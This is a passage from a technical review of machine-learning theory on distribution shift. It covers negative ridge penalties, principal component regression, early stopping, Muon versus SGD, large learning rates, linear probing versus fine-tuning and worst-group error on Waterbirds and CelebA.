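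One of the paper's examples has 1.5 features per example, noise variance 0.01 and a w of squared length 0.5. The left side is 1.67 and the right side is 1.54, so the condition that guarantees a negative penalty is best holds only narrowly. The right side grows quickly near the interpolation threshold. With 1.1 features per example the cube is 1,331, so with noise variance 0.01 and a signal of length 1, the ratio on the left would have to exceed 14.

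The table shows the trade-off for 1,000 examples, 2,000 features of variance 1, true weights of length 1 and noise of variance 0.05. The shift raises the variance along w to 4 and leaves the other variances at 1, so the average variance barely changes. The errors come from the paper's formula.

| Penalty λ | Share of each weight recovered | In-distribution error | Shifted error |
|---|---|---|---|
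| 100 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 1.42 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.30 |
| −120 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 1.17 |

The first row uses the best penalty for the training population, and the last row uses roughly the best penalty for the test population. The negative penalty helps modestly after the shift, but the model still loses over 40% of the signal because 1,000 examples cannot determine 2,000 weights.

Patil and colleagues show that averaging many unpenalised models, each fitted to a random subset of the training data, has the same effect as a positive ridge penalty. Ensembling therefore cannot replace a negative penalty. When there are more features than examples, the best penalty can be negative, so such an ensemble can perform worse than the best ridge model.

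### When the relation between input and label changes

If the true weights change from w to w′ while the inputs keep their distribution, the best penalty can be negative even with fewer features than examples. For nearly noise-free labels, Patil and colleagues' Theorem 5 gives the condition

Σ (vᵢ/(vᵢ + κ))² wᵢ(w′ᵢ − wᵢ) > 0 for every κ ≥ 0.

With equal variances, this means that the new weights must extend further in the direction of w than w does. The simplest example is a shift that doubles every weight. Ordinary least squares estimates the old weights without bias, so its predictions are half as large as they should be in the new population. A negative penalty makes the fitted weights larger, which corrects part of this error.

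Suppose there are 500 features of variance 1, 1,000 examples, true weights of length 1 and noise of variance 0.01. After the true weights double, the unpenalised fit has an excess error of 1.01. The best penalty, about −65, lowers this to 0.77 by lengthening the fitted weights by 19% on average. Lengthening them further would increase the variance by more than it reduced the squared bias. When features outnumber examples, the theorem also requires the alignment of signal and training variance that makes a negative penalty best without shift.

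A negative λ can only partly correct for a change that increases the norm of the old weights. If the weights halved instead, a stronger positive penalty would be better. The training data contain no information about which change will occur.

### Handwritten digits with some classes removed

Patil and colleagues also looked for negative penalties in their MNIST experiment, where the model predicts a digit's value and the test set lacks more and more of the digits. Here they used 64 training images and averaged the errors over 100 random training samples.

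| Digits removed from the test set | Best λ per training example |
|---|---|
| none | 1.03 |
| 4 | 0.48 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.00 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | −0.48 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 1.44 |

According to the paper's caption, the best penalty becomes gradually more negative, but the last value is positive, as an appendix confirms. The appendix suggests that removing the digit 1 weakened the alignment between signal and shift. The lowest achievable error rose with each step.

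The first four rows may have a simpler explanation. The model has an unpenalised intercept, so a stronger penalty pulls predictions towards the average training label, about 4.5. Removing 4, then 3, then 2 leaves digits that are further from 4.5 on average. If all ten digits are equally common, the average squared distance rises from 8.25 to 9.1, 10.0 and 10.5, which favours less shrinkage at each step. Removing 1 as well lowers it to 10.3, which is in the right direction but too small a change to explain a penalty of 1.44. The experiment shows that the best penalty can change sign on real images, but it is weaker evidence for the particular alignment condition.

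### Tuning on the wrong distribution

People usually choose λ by its error on held-out data from the training distribution. In the example with 2,000 features, this would select λ = 100, which has a shifted error of 1.42. Another penalty lowers the shifted error to 1.17, but it would not be selected because its in-distribution error is 0.65 instead of 0.54. Most software would not test that penalty at all, because it searches only positive values of λ.

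Under covariate shift, held-out training data can still provide an estimate of error on the test population if each example is weighted by its density ratio, the probability density of its input in the test population divided by that in the training population. A 2007 paper cited in *Spectral Algorithms under Covariate Shift* (2025) applied this importance weighting to cross-validation. *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026) notes that an unbiased estimate of this error generally needs importance weights, even when the model is correctly specified and the best predictor can therefore be found without them. Choosing λ requires an estimate of the error, so validation may need weights even when training does not.

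Such weights can be very uneven. If the training inputs are Gaussian and the variance along one direction rises from 1 to 4, a held-out example three training standard deviations from the mean in that direction counts 29 times as much as one at the mean. A few unusual examples can then determine λ.

Another approach chooses the penalty using unlabelled test inputs. A preliminary model assigns labels to these inputs, called pseudo-labels, and the practitioner compares candidate penalties by how well the predictions of the models fitted with them match the pseudo-labels. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) applies pseudo-labels to a broader class of models than squared-error regression. According to the paper, a penalty tuned on the training distribution may do poorly when test inputs concentrate in directions that the training data cover weakly. The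 paper's guarantees hold only for covariate shift. If the relation between input and label changes, the pseudo-labels still reflect the old relation, and the practitioner may choose the wrong penalty.

For kernel ridge regression, *Optimal Neural Estimation for High-Dimensional Nonparametric Regression under Multisource Covariate Shift* (2026) reports that Wang (2026) chose λ in this way and obtained nearly the best possible worst-case rate at which error falls with sample size. The method adapts to the shift even when its size is not known in advance. This is a stronger result than a successful experiment, but it does not guarantee the best λ for any given dataset.

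### Where no ridge penalty is enough

Even the best possible λ may leave a large error, because ridge regression uses the same λ for every direction. It multiplies the weight on direction i by about nvᵢ/(nvᵢ + λ), where vᵢ is the variance in that direction, so a penalty strong enough to suppress the noisy weights on minor directions also shrinks the weights on major ones. This is why no λ can bring the error below order 1/√n in Tang and colleagues' example, which has about √n minor directions, each with variance about 1/√n.

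The major directions there have variance 1 and carry the whole signal, and the test inputs have variance 1 in every direction. With label noise of variance 1 and true weights of length 1, the two competing errors are roughly

- n/(√n + λ)² from noise in the minor weights;
- (λ/(n + λ))² from shrinkage of the major weights.

For λ well between √n and n, these are close to n/λ² and λ²/n². Their product is 1/n whatever λ is, so their sum cannot be much below 2/√n. If λ is below √n, the first error is at least 1/4, and if λ is above n, the second is. The best choice is near n^0.75. For 10,000 examples and 100 minor directions, the formulas give these errors:

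| Penalty λ | Noise in the minor weights | Shrinkage of the major weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.25 |

Principal component regression avoids the trade-off by keeping some directions and dropping the rest. The version that Tang and colleagues analyse splits the training data into two halves of n examples each:

1. It computes the covariance matrix of the inputs in the first half and takes the k directions with the largest variance.
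2. It projects the inputs of the second half onto these k directions and fits ordinary least squares to the projected inputs.

The fitted weights are exactly zero outside the estimated k-dimensional space. If that space is correct, variation in the minor directions at test time adds no error, however large it is. With 10 major directions and 10,000 examples in the second half, the noise error is 10/10,000 = 0.001, compared with at least 0.016 for ridge regression.

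The estimated space is never exactly right. Tang and colleagues' Theorem 5 bounds the excess error, up to a constant factor, by

(σ²/n) Σ sᵢ/vᵢ over i ≤ k, plus ‖w‖² (v₁/v_k)² SΔ²,

where S is the largest test variance in any direction and Δ measures the distance between the estimated space and the true one. With high probability, Δ is at most of order

v₁/(v_k − v_{k+1}) × √(r/n),

where r is the total training variance divided by v₁. Since Δ² falls in proportion to 1/n, the whole error does too.

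This depends on a clear gap between the major and minor variances. If v₁ and v_k are both 1 and v_{k+1} is 0.01, the first factor in Δ is about 1. If v_{k+1} is 0.9, the factor is 10, and the bound on the second part of the error becomes a hundred times as large. The ratio r must also be small compared with n, and it may not be if very many minor directions add up to a large total variance.

Principal component regression also needs the signal to lie mainly in the major directions, because it chooses directions by the variance of the inputs and ignores the labels. It drops a low-variance feature even if that feature determines the label. Ridge regression with many minor directions would lose most of such a signal too, which makes this less of a disadvantage. Unlike benign overfitting, principal component regression does not need the minor directions to have a high effective rank.

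In simulations with 10 major directions, the error of principal component regression fell as n^−0.99. The error of ridge regression fell as n^−0.48 with the best of four penalties, n^0.75. Both rates agree closely with the theory. However, the example has only about k + √n features, so it is not over-parameterised.

The same trade-off appears with more features than examples. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, 10 major directions of variance 1, and 100,000 minor directions with a total training variance of 10. If every direction has variance 1 at test time, the approximations for ridge regression give an error of about 0.05 at the best λ. For principal component regression, the noise error is again 0.001 and the error from estimating the space is of similar size. Principal component regression can therefore keep its advantage with many parameters, but only if the variance of the minor directions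 rises a lot at test time. If these directions vary little at test time, ridge regression or even the minimum-norm interpolator can reach a rate of 1/n, and neither requires choosing k.

### Kernel ridge regression and the density ratio

Recent work on kernel ridge regression describes a shift by the density ratio w(x) instead of by variances along fixed directions. According to the summary in *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression* (Della Vecchia, De Vito and colleagues, 2025), the penalty alone is enough if the kernel's function space contains the true function and the density ratio has an upper bound. Ma and colleagues proved in 2023 that ordinary kernel ridge regression with a suitable λ is then minimax optimal, meaning that no method has a faster worst-case rate. For density ratios without an upper bound, *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under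 Covariate Shift* cites a 2023 result that achieves the optimal rate by truncating the importance weights, which stops a few examples from dominating the fit.

When the function space does not contain the true function, the best approximation depends on where the inputs lie. For example, the best straight-line fit to y = x² has slope 1 for inputs spread symmetrically around 0.5, and slope 3 for inputs spread symmetrically around 1.5. Unweighted regression approaches the best fit for the training population even with a well-tuned λ, so importance weights are necessary.

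With positive weights, the fitted function is a sum of kernel functions centred on the training inputs, with coefficients

c = (K + nλD)⁻¹y,

where K holds the similarities between training inputs and D is a diagonal matrix with entries 1/w(xᵢ). Importance weighting therefore gives each training example its own penalty, nλ/w(xᵢ). Inputs that are common in the test population get a weak penalty and the model fits their labels closely. Inputs that are rare there get a strong one.

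The main contribution of Della Vecchia and colleagues is a version that needs less computation because it uses only m of the n training inputs as centres. It chooses them at random, favouring inputs that the others represent poorly. With 100,000 examples and 1,000 centres, the largest matrix shrinks from 10 billion entries to 100 million. Both λ and the limit on the number of centres restrict the model, and the limit does so in much the same way as limiting the number of principal components. Della Vecchia and colleagues find conditions under which this version matches the best known rates for the full method. When the density ratio is unbounded, these conditions limit all its moments, not just the second.

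In practice the density ratio is usually unknown. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) estimates it, then uses the estimate in importance-weighted spectral algorithms. These methods, which include kernel ridge regression, shrink each direction by a chosen function of its variance.

Conditions on the density ratio exclude many of the shifts that the linear theory allows. For Gaussian inputs, the ratio is unbounded if the test variance exceeds the training variance in even one direction, and its second moment is infinite if the test variance is at least twice the training variance. In Tang and colleagues' example, the variance of each minor direction rises by a factor of about √n, which is far more than two. The result that kernel ridge regression is optimal for mild shifts therefore does not contradict this example, in which every ridge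 penalty fails.

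## What gradient descent selects: stopping time, optimiser and starting point

A ridge penalty or a cut-off on principal components restricts a model explicitly. Gradient descent also restricts it, through the stopping time, the update rule and the initial weights. When gradient descent starts from zero and runs to convergence on a linear model, it gives the minimum-norm interpolator, but practitioners often stop earlier, modify the update or start from a pretrained model. Each of these choices can change the error under distribution shift, sometimes without changing the training error.

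### Early stopping as regularisation

Suppose gradient descent minimises half the mean squared training error of a linear model. Take one principal direction of the training sample, and let v be the sample variance along it. The slope of the error in this direction is v times the gap between the current weight and the best-fitting one, so a step of size η multiplies the gap by 1 − ηv. After t steps from zero, the model has reached a fraction

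1 − (1 − ηv)^t

of the best-fitting weight. Ridge regression reaches the fraction

v/(v + λ/n).

*Implicit vs. Explicit Regularization for High-Dimensional Gradient Descent* (Stark and Steinberger, 2025) derives the first formula for any starting point and step size. When the steps are small, the formula is close to 1 − e^(−ηtv), so η and t matter only through their product ηt, which I will call the training time. The table compares a training time of 100 with a ridge penalty of λ/n = 1/100.

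| Variance v | Gradient descent | Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.909 |
| 0.01 | 0.632 | 0.500 |
| 0.001 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Gradient descent and ridge regression both fit the high-variance directions first and leave the low-variance ones almost at zero. They differ mainly for the high-variance directions: gradient descent has learned the direction of variance 0.1 almost completely, while ridge regression still shrinks it by 9%. The unlearned part falls exponentially with the variance v for gradient descent, but only as 1/v for ridge regression.

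This difference is large enough to matter in Tang and colleagues' example, where every ridge penalty does badly. The table gives the approximate shifted error from shrinkage and from noise in the minor weights, again for 10,000 examples and 100 minor directions with training variance 0.01.

| Stopping time or penalty tuned for | Gradient descent | Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| the test population | 0.002 | 0.016 |
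| the training population | 0.003 | 0.085 |

The best training time is about 4 for the test population and about 6 for the training population. By time 6, gradient descent has learned 99.8% of each major weight and only 6% of the noise in each minor one, so stopping somewhat too late adds little error. As n grows, gradient descent's error falls roughly as (log n)²/n, compared with 1/√n for ridge regression with the best penalty. However, the major and minor variances are far apart in this example, and early stopping would separate the major weights from the minor ones less cleanly if the variances were closer.

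### The best stopping time depends on the test population

When the true weights are random with equal spread, the ridge penalty λ = pσ²/α² is best for every test covariance. No stopping time has this property. Write μ for that penalty per training example. In a direction of variance v, the expected error is lowest at training time

ln(1 + v/μ)/v.

With μ = 0.01, this is 4.6 for a direction of variance 1, 69 for variance 0.01 and almost 100 for variance 0.0001. Low-variance directions need much longer training than high-variance ones, which start to fit noise early. A shift towards low-variance directions therefore calls for longer training.

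Each direction, at its own best stopping time, has reached the fraction v/(v + μ), which is also ridge's fraction at the best penalty. Ridge regression shrinks every direction by the right amount at once, whereas gradient descent stops in all of them at the same time. This is why, as Stark and Steinberger prove, early-stopped gradient descent never matches the best ridge error in this setting, except in degenerate cases. They recommend running gradient descent on the ridge objective instead. If λ is at least pσ²/α², the error then falls with every step, so early stopping is unnecessary. Their theorem assumes that training and test inputs have the same covariance, but with small enough steps the error falls in each direction separately, so it also falls under any covariate shift.

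In this setting, however, a single stopping time can't do much worse than ridge. For small steps, and with λ/n = 1/(ηt), gradient descent always learns more of each weight than ridge does, but at most 1.30 times as much. The error from noise grows with the square of the fraction learned, so it is at most 1.69 times ridge's. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani proved this bound in 2019 for random weights with equal spread. Because the comparison holds in each direction separately, the same constant applies to any test covariance.

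### Gradient descent, ridge and a single pass through the data

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, do not assume that the signal has equal weight in every direction, which is rarely true of real signals. They prove that for every ridge penalty there is a stopping time at which gradient descent has at most a constant multiple of ridge's error. The constant depends on the tails of the inputs and on a limit on the signal-to-noise ratio. Stopping early, like an explicit penalty, adds to the implicit penalty T from the minor directions, so the total penalty per training example is 1/(ηt) + T/n.

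There is no such guarantee in the other direction, because ridge regression's error can be larger by a power of n even at its best penalty. This happens when the signal lies mostly in high-variance directions, where ridge keeps shrinking weights that gradient descent has already learned. In one case covered by the theorem, the variances fall as i^(−1.5) and gradient descent reaches an error of order n^(−0.9), while ridge can do no better than n^(−0.75). At these rates, a thousand times more data divides gradient descent's error by about 500 and ridge's by about 180.

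These results concern in-distribution error, so they don't rule out large errors in directions that hardly vary in the training data. In the example from Tang and colleagues, gradient descent keeps its advantage under one shift, but this doesn't extend the theorem to other shifts.

Wu and colleagues also compare gradient descent with one-pass stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each example and uses every example once. Each method outperforms the other on some problems. A single pass limits how far the weights can move, so SGD may fail to learn low-variance directions that carry signal.

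Their example has one major direction of variance n^(−0.9) and at least n² − 1 minor directions with a total variance of about 1. The minor directions impose an implicit penalty of about 1/n per example. Gradient descent therefore underestimates the major weight by a fraction of about n^(−0.1) however long it trains, and its error stays above order n^(−0.2) even without label noise. SGD avoids the penalty because each new example is nearly perpendicular to the earlier ones in the minor directions. What the minor weights have learned from earlier examples hardly affects the new residual, which still reflects the full error in the major weight. SGD's error is of order (log n)/n.

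However, SGD's better exponent gives it an advantage only on extremely large datasets. With the step sizes in the theorem and 10,000 examples, SGD still misses about 76% of the signal's variance, while converged gradient descent misses only about 8%. By the same formulas, SGD overtakes gradient descent at around 10³⁰ examples. The example shows that SGD can do better in principle, but it gives no reason to prefer SGD on a dataset of ordinary size. Wu and colleagues also prove that gradient descent is never worse than SGD by more than a constant factor when the variances fall quickly and without large jumps, as power laws do. This condition excludes the variances that permit benign overfitting.

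### Rescaling directions for a known test population

How far gradient descent, SGD and ridge regression fit a direction depends on its variance in the training data, regardless of its variance in the test population. *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* derives a method that is minimax optimal up to constant factors when the training and test covariances are known and the true weights lie within a given ellipsoid.

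The method starts from an unbiased estimate of the weights, which it gets by averaging each input times its label and multiplying by the inverse of the training covariance. It then multiplies this estimate by a matrix A, called a preconditioner. If the two populations share their principal directions and the ellipsoid is a ball of radius 1, A simply multiplies the weight on direction i by a number aᵢ. The best numbers minimise

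(largest value of sᵢ(1 − aᵢ)²) + (c/n) Σ sᵢaᵢ²/vᵢ,

where c depends on the noise and on the training inputs. The first part is the worst-case bias and the second is the variance. If B is the worst-case bias at the optimum, the solution is

aᵢ = 1 − √(B/sᵢ),

or zero when sᵢ is below B. The training variances affect only the level B. Once B is fixed, the test variance alone decides how much of each weight to keep.

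The next table applies this to two directions with training variances 1 and 0.01, taking c/n = 0.01. A ridge penalty of λ/n = 0.01 would keep 99% of the weight in the first direction and 50% in the second, whatever the test population.

| Test variances | Kept in the first direction | Kept in the second direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.01 (no shift) | 95% | 45% |
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 and 0.0001 | 99% | 0.5% |

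When the second direction nearly vanishes at test time, the method shrinks its weight almost to zero, which avoids most of the variance of estimating it. In the middle row, the method halves the first weight even though the data determine it well, because it uses a minimax criterion. The second direction already sets the worst-case bias, so shrinking the first as much lowers the variance without increasing that bias. Someone who did not expect the worst case would keep more of the first weight.

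The paper points out that unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate both covariances, though an over-parameterised problem needs a lot of them.

### When accelerated SGD comes close

The same paper analyses how well SGD does without this knowledge in a single pass with shrinking step sizes. It covers SGD with and without momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. Both versions learn the k directions with the largest training variance almost fully and leave the rest near zero. In effect, they use a preconditioner with ones for those k directions and zeros for the rest.

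How close this comes to the optimum depends on three exponents. Suppose the training variances vᵢ fall as i^(−a), the squared true weights can be as large as vᵢ^(h−1), and the ratios sᵢ/vᵢ are at most of order vᵢ^r. A small h allows more signal in low-variance directions, and a negative r means the shift favours those directions. For a = 2, plain SGD attains the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, if h is at least 1/2. With momentum, it does so for any h above 1/6, as long as r is greater than −h. Momentum helps by letting the optimiser reach more directions in a single pass. The optimiser doesn't need a covariance matrix, but its step size and momentum must be tuned to the problem.

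Even the best possible rate can be slow. With a = 2 and h = 1, the error falls as n^(−2/3) when the ratios sᵢ/vᵢ have an upper bound and as n^(−1/3) when r = −1/2. A thousandfold increase in data divides the error by 100 in the first case and by 10 in the second.

The paper also gives an example in which the shifted error stays flat and then drops. The test inputs vary equally in the first d₀ directions, so the model has to learn all of them, and SGD learns them in order of training variance. With a = 2, the drop comes at a sample size of order d₀³, which is about 1,000 for 10 directions and a million for 100. The in-distribution error falls steadily throughout, so the drop can't be predicted from it. The paper suggests this as a simple model of abilities that appear suddenly in large language models.

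### Learning features one at a time or all at once

In a network with several layers, the optimiser affects which features the model learns as well as how far it fits each one. Even in a two-layer linear network that starts from small weights, gradient descent learns features one after another, and the time each feature takes to appear is inversely proportional to how strongly it is associated with the output in the training data.

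Muon, an optimiser introduced in 2024, decomposes the update of each weight matrix into perpendicular components and gives them all the same size. Developers have adopted it because it trains models quickly, and DeepSeek-V4 was trained with it. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) studies how making the components equal in size affects the learned solution.

In the linear analysis, simplified Muon increases the learned strength of every feature at the same rate, as the square of training time, until the feature reaches its full strength. If one feature has strength 4 and another has strength 1, gradient descent takes four times as long to learn the weaker feature as the stronger one. Simplified Muon fully learns the weaker feature at time 1, when it has learned a quarter of the stronger one, and fully learns the stronger one at time 2. If training stops in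 between, a model trained by gradient descent relies mostly on the stronger feature, while one trained by Muon relies on both.

Whether this is an advantage depends on which feature is spurious. Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to every MNIST training image, in a position that identified the label, and trained a small convolutional network on these images for ten passes. They then tested the network on digits without the pixel and on digits with the pixel in the position for a different label.

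With the pixel at its standard brightness, the network trained with SGD relied on the digit for much longer than the one trained with Muon, and reached a higher peak accuracy on digits without the pixel. At the end of training, when the two cues disagreed, the SGD network still followed the digit more often, while the Muon network followed the pixel more often. With a brighter pixel, the ranking reversed. SGD learned the pixel first, while Muon still learned the digit alongside it. The ranking also reversed when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel.

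The peak accuracies come from checking the network on shifted data during training, which a practitioner usually can't do. In both networks, a linear classifier trained on the last hidden layer could recover either the digit or the pixel almost perfectly. The optimiser therefore changed how much weight the output gave to each feature, and retraining the output layer might change that weighting again.

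Two further experiments tested whether networks discover a structure that different inputs share. In the first, a linear network translated between seven input formats and seven output formats but saw only 14 of the 49 combinations in training. It produced correct outputs for the unseen combinations when trained with SGD, but failed on them when trained with simplified Muon, even though it fitted the training combinations equally well. In the second, a two-layer transformer learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with SGD, it handled the unseen step of −2 nearly as well as the step of 2, but when trained with Muon it did poorly on −2.

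The transformer result is fragile, because SGD also failed on the unseen step when Dragutinović and colleagues added layer normalisation or the usual feed-forward layers, or switched to cross-entropy loss. All three are standard in language models, so the result is weak evidence about large transformers, which developers rarely train with plain SGD. The pixel experiment is stronger evidence because it agrees with the linear theory in both directions.

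### Large learning rates

The step size can also change which features a network uses. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained image classifiers on data in which an easy cue usually matched the label. On coloured digits, for example, the colour matched the label in 97.5% of the training images but was unrelated to it in the test images. When training a network from scratch, they continued until it fitted every training label.

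Accuracy on the test images generally rose with the learning rate until training became unstable. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the learning rates tried.

| Data and network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, fully connected network | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Coloured digits, ResNet18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Coloured digits, ResNet50 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Dim digit beside a bright misleading one, ResNet50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
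| Photograph joined to a misleading digit, ResNet18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| Photographs of faces, pretrained transformer (worst group) | 40.9% | 48.2% |

On the coloured digits, all networks of the same architecture had the same training accuracy, so the differences come from which exact fit the optimiser reached. The range was much wider for the two ResNets than for the fully connected network. Someone comparing model sizes at a single learning rate could therefore mistake an effect of the learning rate for an effect of size.

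Barsbey and colleagues trace the effect to the few training images that contradict the easy cue. A network learns the cue first, whatever the learning rate, and so misclassifies those images. Large steps quickly make its outputs more extreme, and cross-entropy loss is very high for confident mistakes. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, 2.5% of the images contradict the cue and the network favours the class suggested by the cue by a margin of 1. These images then account for about 10% of the total loss. At a margin of 5 they account for 95%, so the next updates mostly correct the reliance on the cue. Training with small steps does not produce this correction, and the network can memorise the exceptions while it keeps using the cue.

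The measurements fit this account. Across training runs, test accuracy correlated strongly with the peak share of the loss that came from the contradicting images. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, a large learning rate gave nearly all of its benefit in the first 1,000 steps, and lowering the rate after that did little harm.

However, other settings can match the accuracy of a large learning rate. On the coloured digits with ResNet18, the best learning rate gave 92.2% in a second set of runs, compared with 91.8% for the best version of a loss that emphasises difficult examples and 89.7% for the best squared-weight penalty. Combining a large learning rate with such a penalty gave 94.3%. On the paired digits, the penalty alone gave 97.1%, slightly better than the 96.4% from the learning rate alone. These are the best results on the shifted test data, so they show what tuning could achieve if the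 practitioner had such data to tune on. The mechanism also needs some examples that contradict the cue, because there are no confident mistakes to correct if the cue agrees with every label, as the bright pixel did in the main Muon experiment.

### Starting from pretrained weights

So far the optimiser has started from zero or small random weights. If a linear model starts from other weights, gradient descent keeps a fraction (1 − ηv)^t of the starting weight in each direction and replaces the rest with the best-fitting weight. The model therefore keeps its starting weights in directions that the new training data do not cover, and good starting weights improve its predictions there, as in Kim and colleagues' transfer method.

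This protection can fail in a model with two layers. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) studies a network that computes features Bx from an input x and predicts v·Bx with a last layer v, often called the head. Pretraining supplies B, and the head starts from zero or random values. Full fine-tuning updates both B and v, while linear probing trains only v.

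The gradient of the loss with respect to B is a sum over training examples of terms that are each a multiple of v times that example's input. If a direction u is perpendicular to every training input, no update changes Bu. Full fine-tuning therefore changes the features only along directions that the fine-tuning data cover. But the head applies to all directions, and it adapts to the changed features.

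As a small example of the damage, suppose there is one feature with pretrained weights (1, 1) and the true weights are (2, 2), so the feature is correct except for its scale. The fine-tuning inputs vary only along the first axis.

1. Linear probing sets the head to 2. The product is (2, 2), which is correct everywhere.
2. Full fine-tuning starts with the head at 0 and moves the head and the first feature weight together. With small steps, the square of the first feature weight minus the square of the head stays at its initial value of 1. Training ends when their product is 2, with the head at about 1.25 and the feature at (1.60, 1). The model's weights are then (2, 1.25).

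Both models fit the fine-tuning data perfectly, but the second model's weight on the second axis is off by 0.75. Early stopping can't fix this, because that weight equals the head, which rises from 0 to 1.25 and never reaches 2. Training the head first fixes the error, because full fine-tuning then starts with the head at 2, where the training error is already zero, and changes nothing.

Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that, as the pretrained features approach the true ones, the error of linear probing under distribution shift becomes negligible compared with that of full fine-tuning, at every point during fine-tuning. With perfect features, training the head before fine-tuning the whole network keeps the error under shift at zero. They call this result a first step, since linear probing alone would also have zero error in that case.

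The argument depends on good features. If the true weights in the small case were (2, 1), linear probing would still give (2, 2), an error of 1 on the second axis, while full fine-tuning would be off by only 0.25. Kumar and colleagues likewise found that full fine-tuning could do better than linear probing after a shift with a weaker pretrained model.

### The 2022 experiments

The comparison of methods covered ten distribution shifts in image classification, including from drawings to photographs and from satellite images of one continent to those of others. The networks were a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, with several kinds of pretraining. The table gives average accuracies.

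| Method | In-distribution | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Linear probing did better than full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The two exceptions were test sets built to resemble the training data closely, as the theory would suggest. Linear probing's average lead was 6.9 points, but it shrinks to 5.0 without DomainNet, where the networks trained on sketches and linear probing reached 79.7% against 55.5% for full fine-tuning.

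Choosing the stopping time and learning rate on the shifted data raised full fine-tuning only to 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing. This supports the claim that early stopping does not fix the problem. The evidence for the mechanism is weaker. On one dataset of animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. In the linear theory, features change only in the directions covered by the training data, but in the network the two changes were almost equal. Training the head first reduced both to about 0.001, so it may help mainly by keeping all the features close to their pretrained values.

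### Work on fine-tuning since 2025

*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) agrees that fine-tuning can distort features, but argues that training the head first only delays the distortion. In its setting, linear probing does not find the best output weights even with unlimited data, so fine-tuning then readjusts them and changes the features at the same time. The paper instead proposes training the layers on different time scales throughout.

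The small case shows why this could work. If the head learns 100 times as fast as the features, full fine-tuning from a zero head ends at (2, 1.96) instead of (2, 1.25). Unlike linear probing, this still lets the features change if the task requires it.

With little data, results depend on the model and the task. *FACT* (2026), on choosing which examples to label for fine-tuning, favours linear probing in most such cases. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) reports that updating a whole vision transformer on limited data often lowers accuracy considerably, even when the head is trained first, but its own results are mixed. In the 2% setting on SUN, a collection of scene photographs, tuning the full model scored 34.8 against 21.0 for the head alone with one pretrained model, and 46.8 against 45.2 with another. These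 scores measure accuracy on the fine-tuning task, not after a further shift.

Other methods keep the whole model near its starting point. *FRAMES-VQA* (2025), a benchmark for fine-tuned models that answer questions about images, includes two of them in its overview. L2-SP adds a penalty on the squared distance from the pretrained weights. WiSE-FT fine-tunes without that penalty and then takes a weighted average of the pretrained and fine-tuned weights.

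In a linear model, L2-SP with penalty strength λ keeps a fraction λ/(nv + λ) of the pretrained weight in a direction where the n fine-tuning examples have variance v, so it keeps most where the data vary least. If fine-tuning has converged, WiSE-FT with a share α on the fine-tuned weights keeps a fraction 1 − α of the pretrained weight in every direction the data cover, however well the data determine the weight there. L2-SP is therefore the better choice when the new data are reliable in their high-variance directions. WiSE-FT makes more sense when a high-variance direction may carry a spurious feature, because L2-SP would replace almost all of the pretrained weight there.

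## Spurious features and why larger models may rely on them

A model that uses a spurious feature loses accuracy if the feature's correlation with the label weakens at test time, mostly in the subgroups where the feature and label disagree. Average error on new data from the training distribution can hide this, because those subgroups are usually small. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that enlarging a model can lower its average error while raising its worst-group error.

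### Waterbirds on land and blond men

They used two image datasets. In Waterbirds, the label is whether the bird is a water or a land species, and the spurious feature is the background that the dataset's makers pasted the bird onto. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the label is blond or non-blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender. The table gives the training groups from LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), *The Group Robustness is in the Details*.

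| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| Non-blond man | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| Blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| Blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% |

Sagawa and colleagues gave every group the same total weight in the training loss, so each waterbird on land counted about 62 times as much as each landbird on land. For CelebA, they trained convolutional networks of increasing width. For Waterbirds, they trained a linear classifier on up to 10,000 random features computed from the output of a fixed, pretrained network.

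On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while networks wide enough to fit every training label had errors above 60%. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, from a model with 90 random features, and no model that fitted every training label had an error below 42.4%. The average error fell as model size increased on both datasets.

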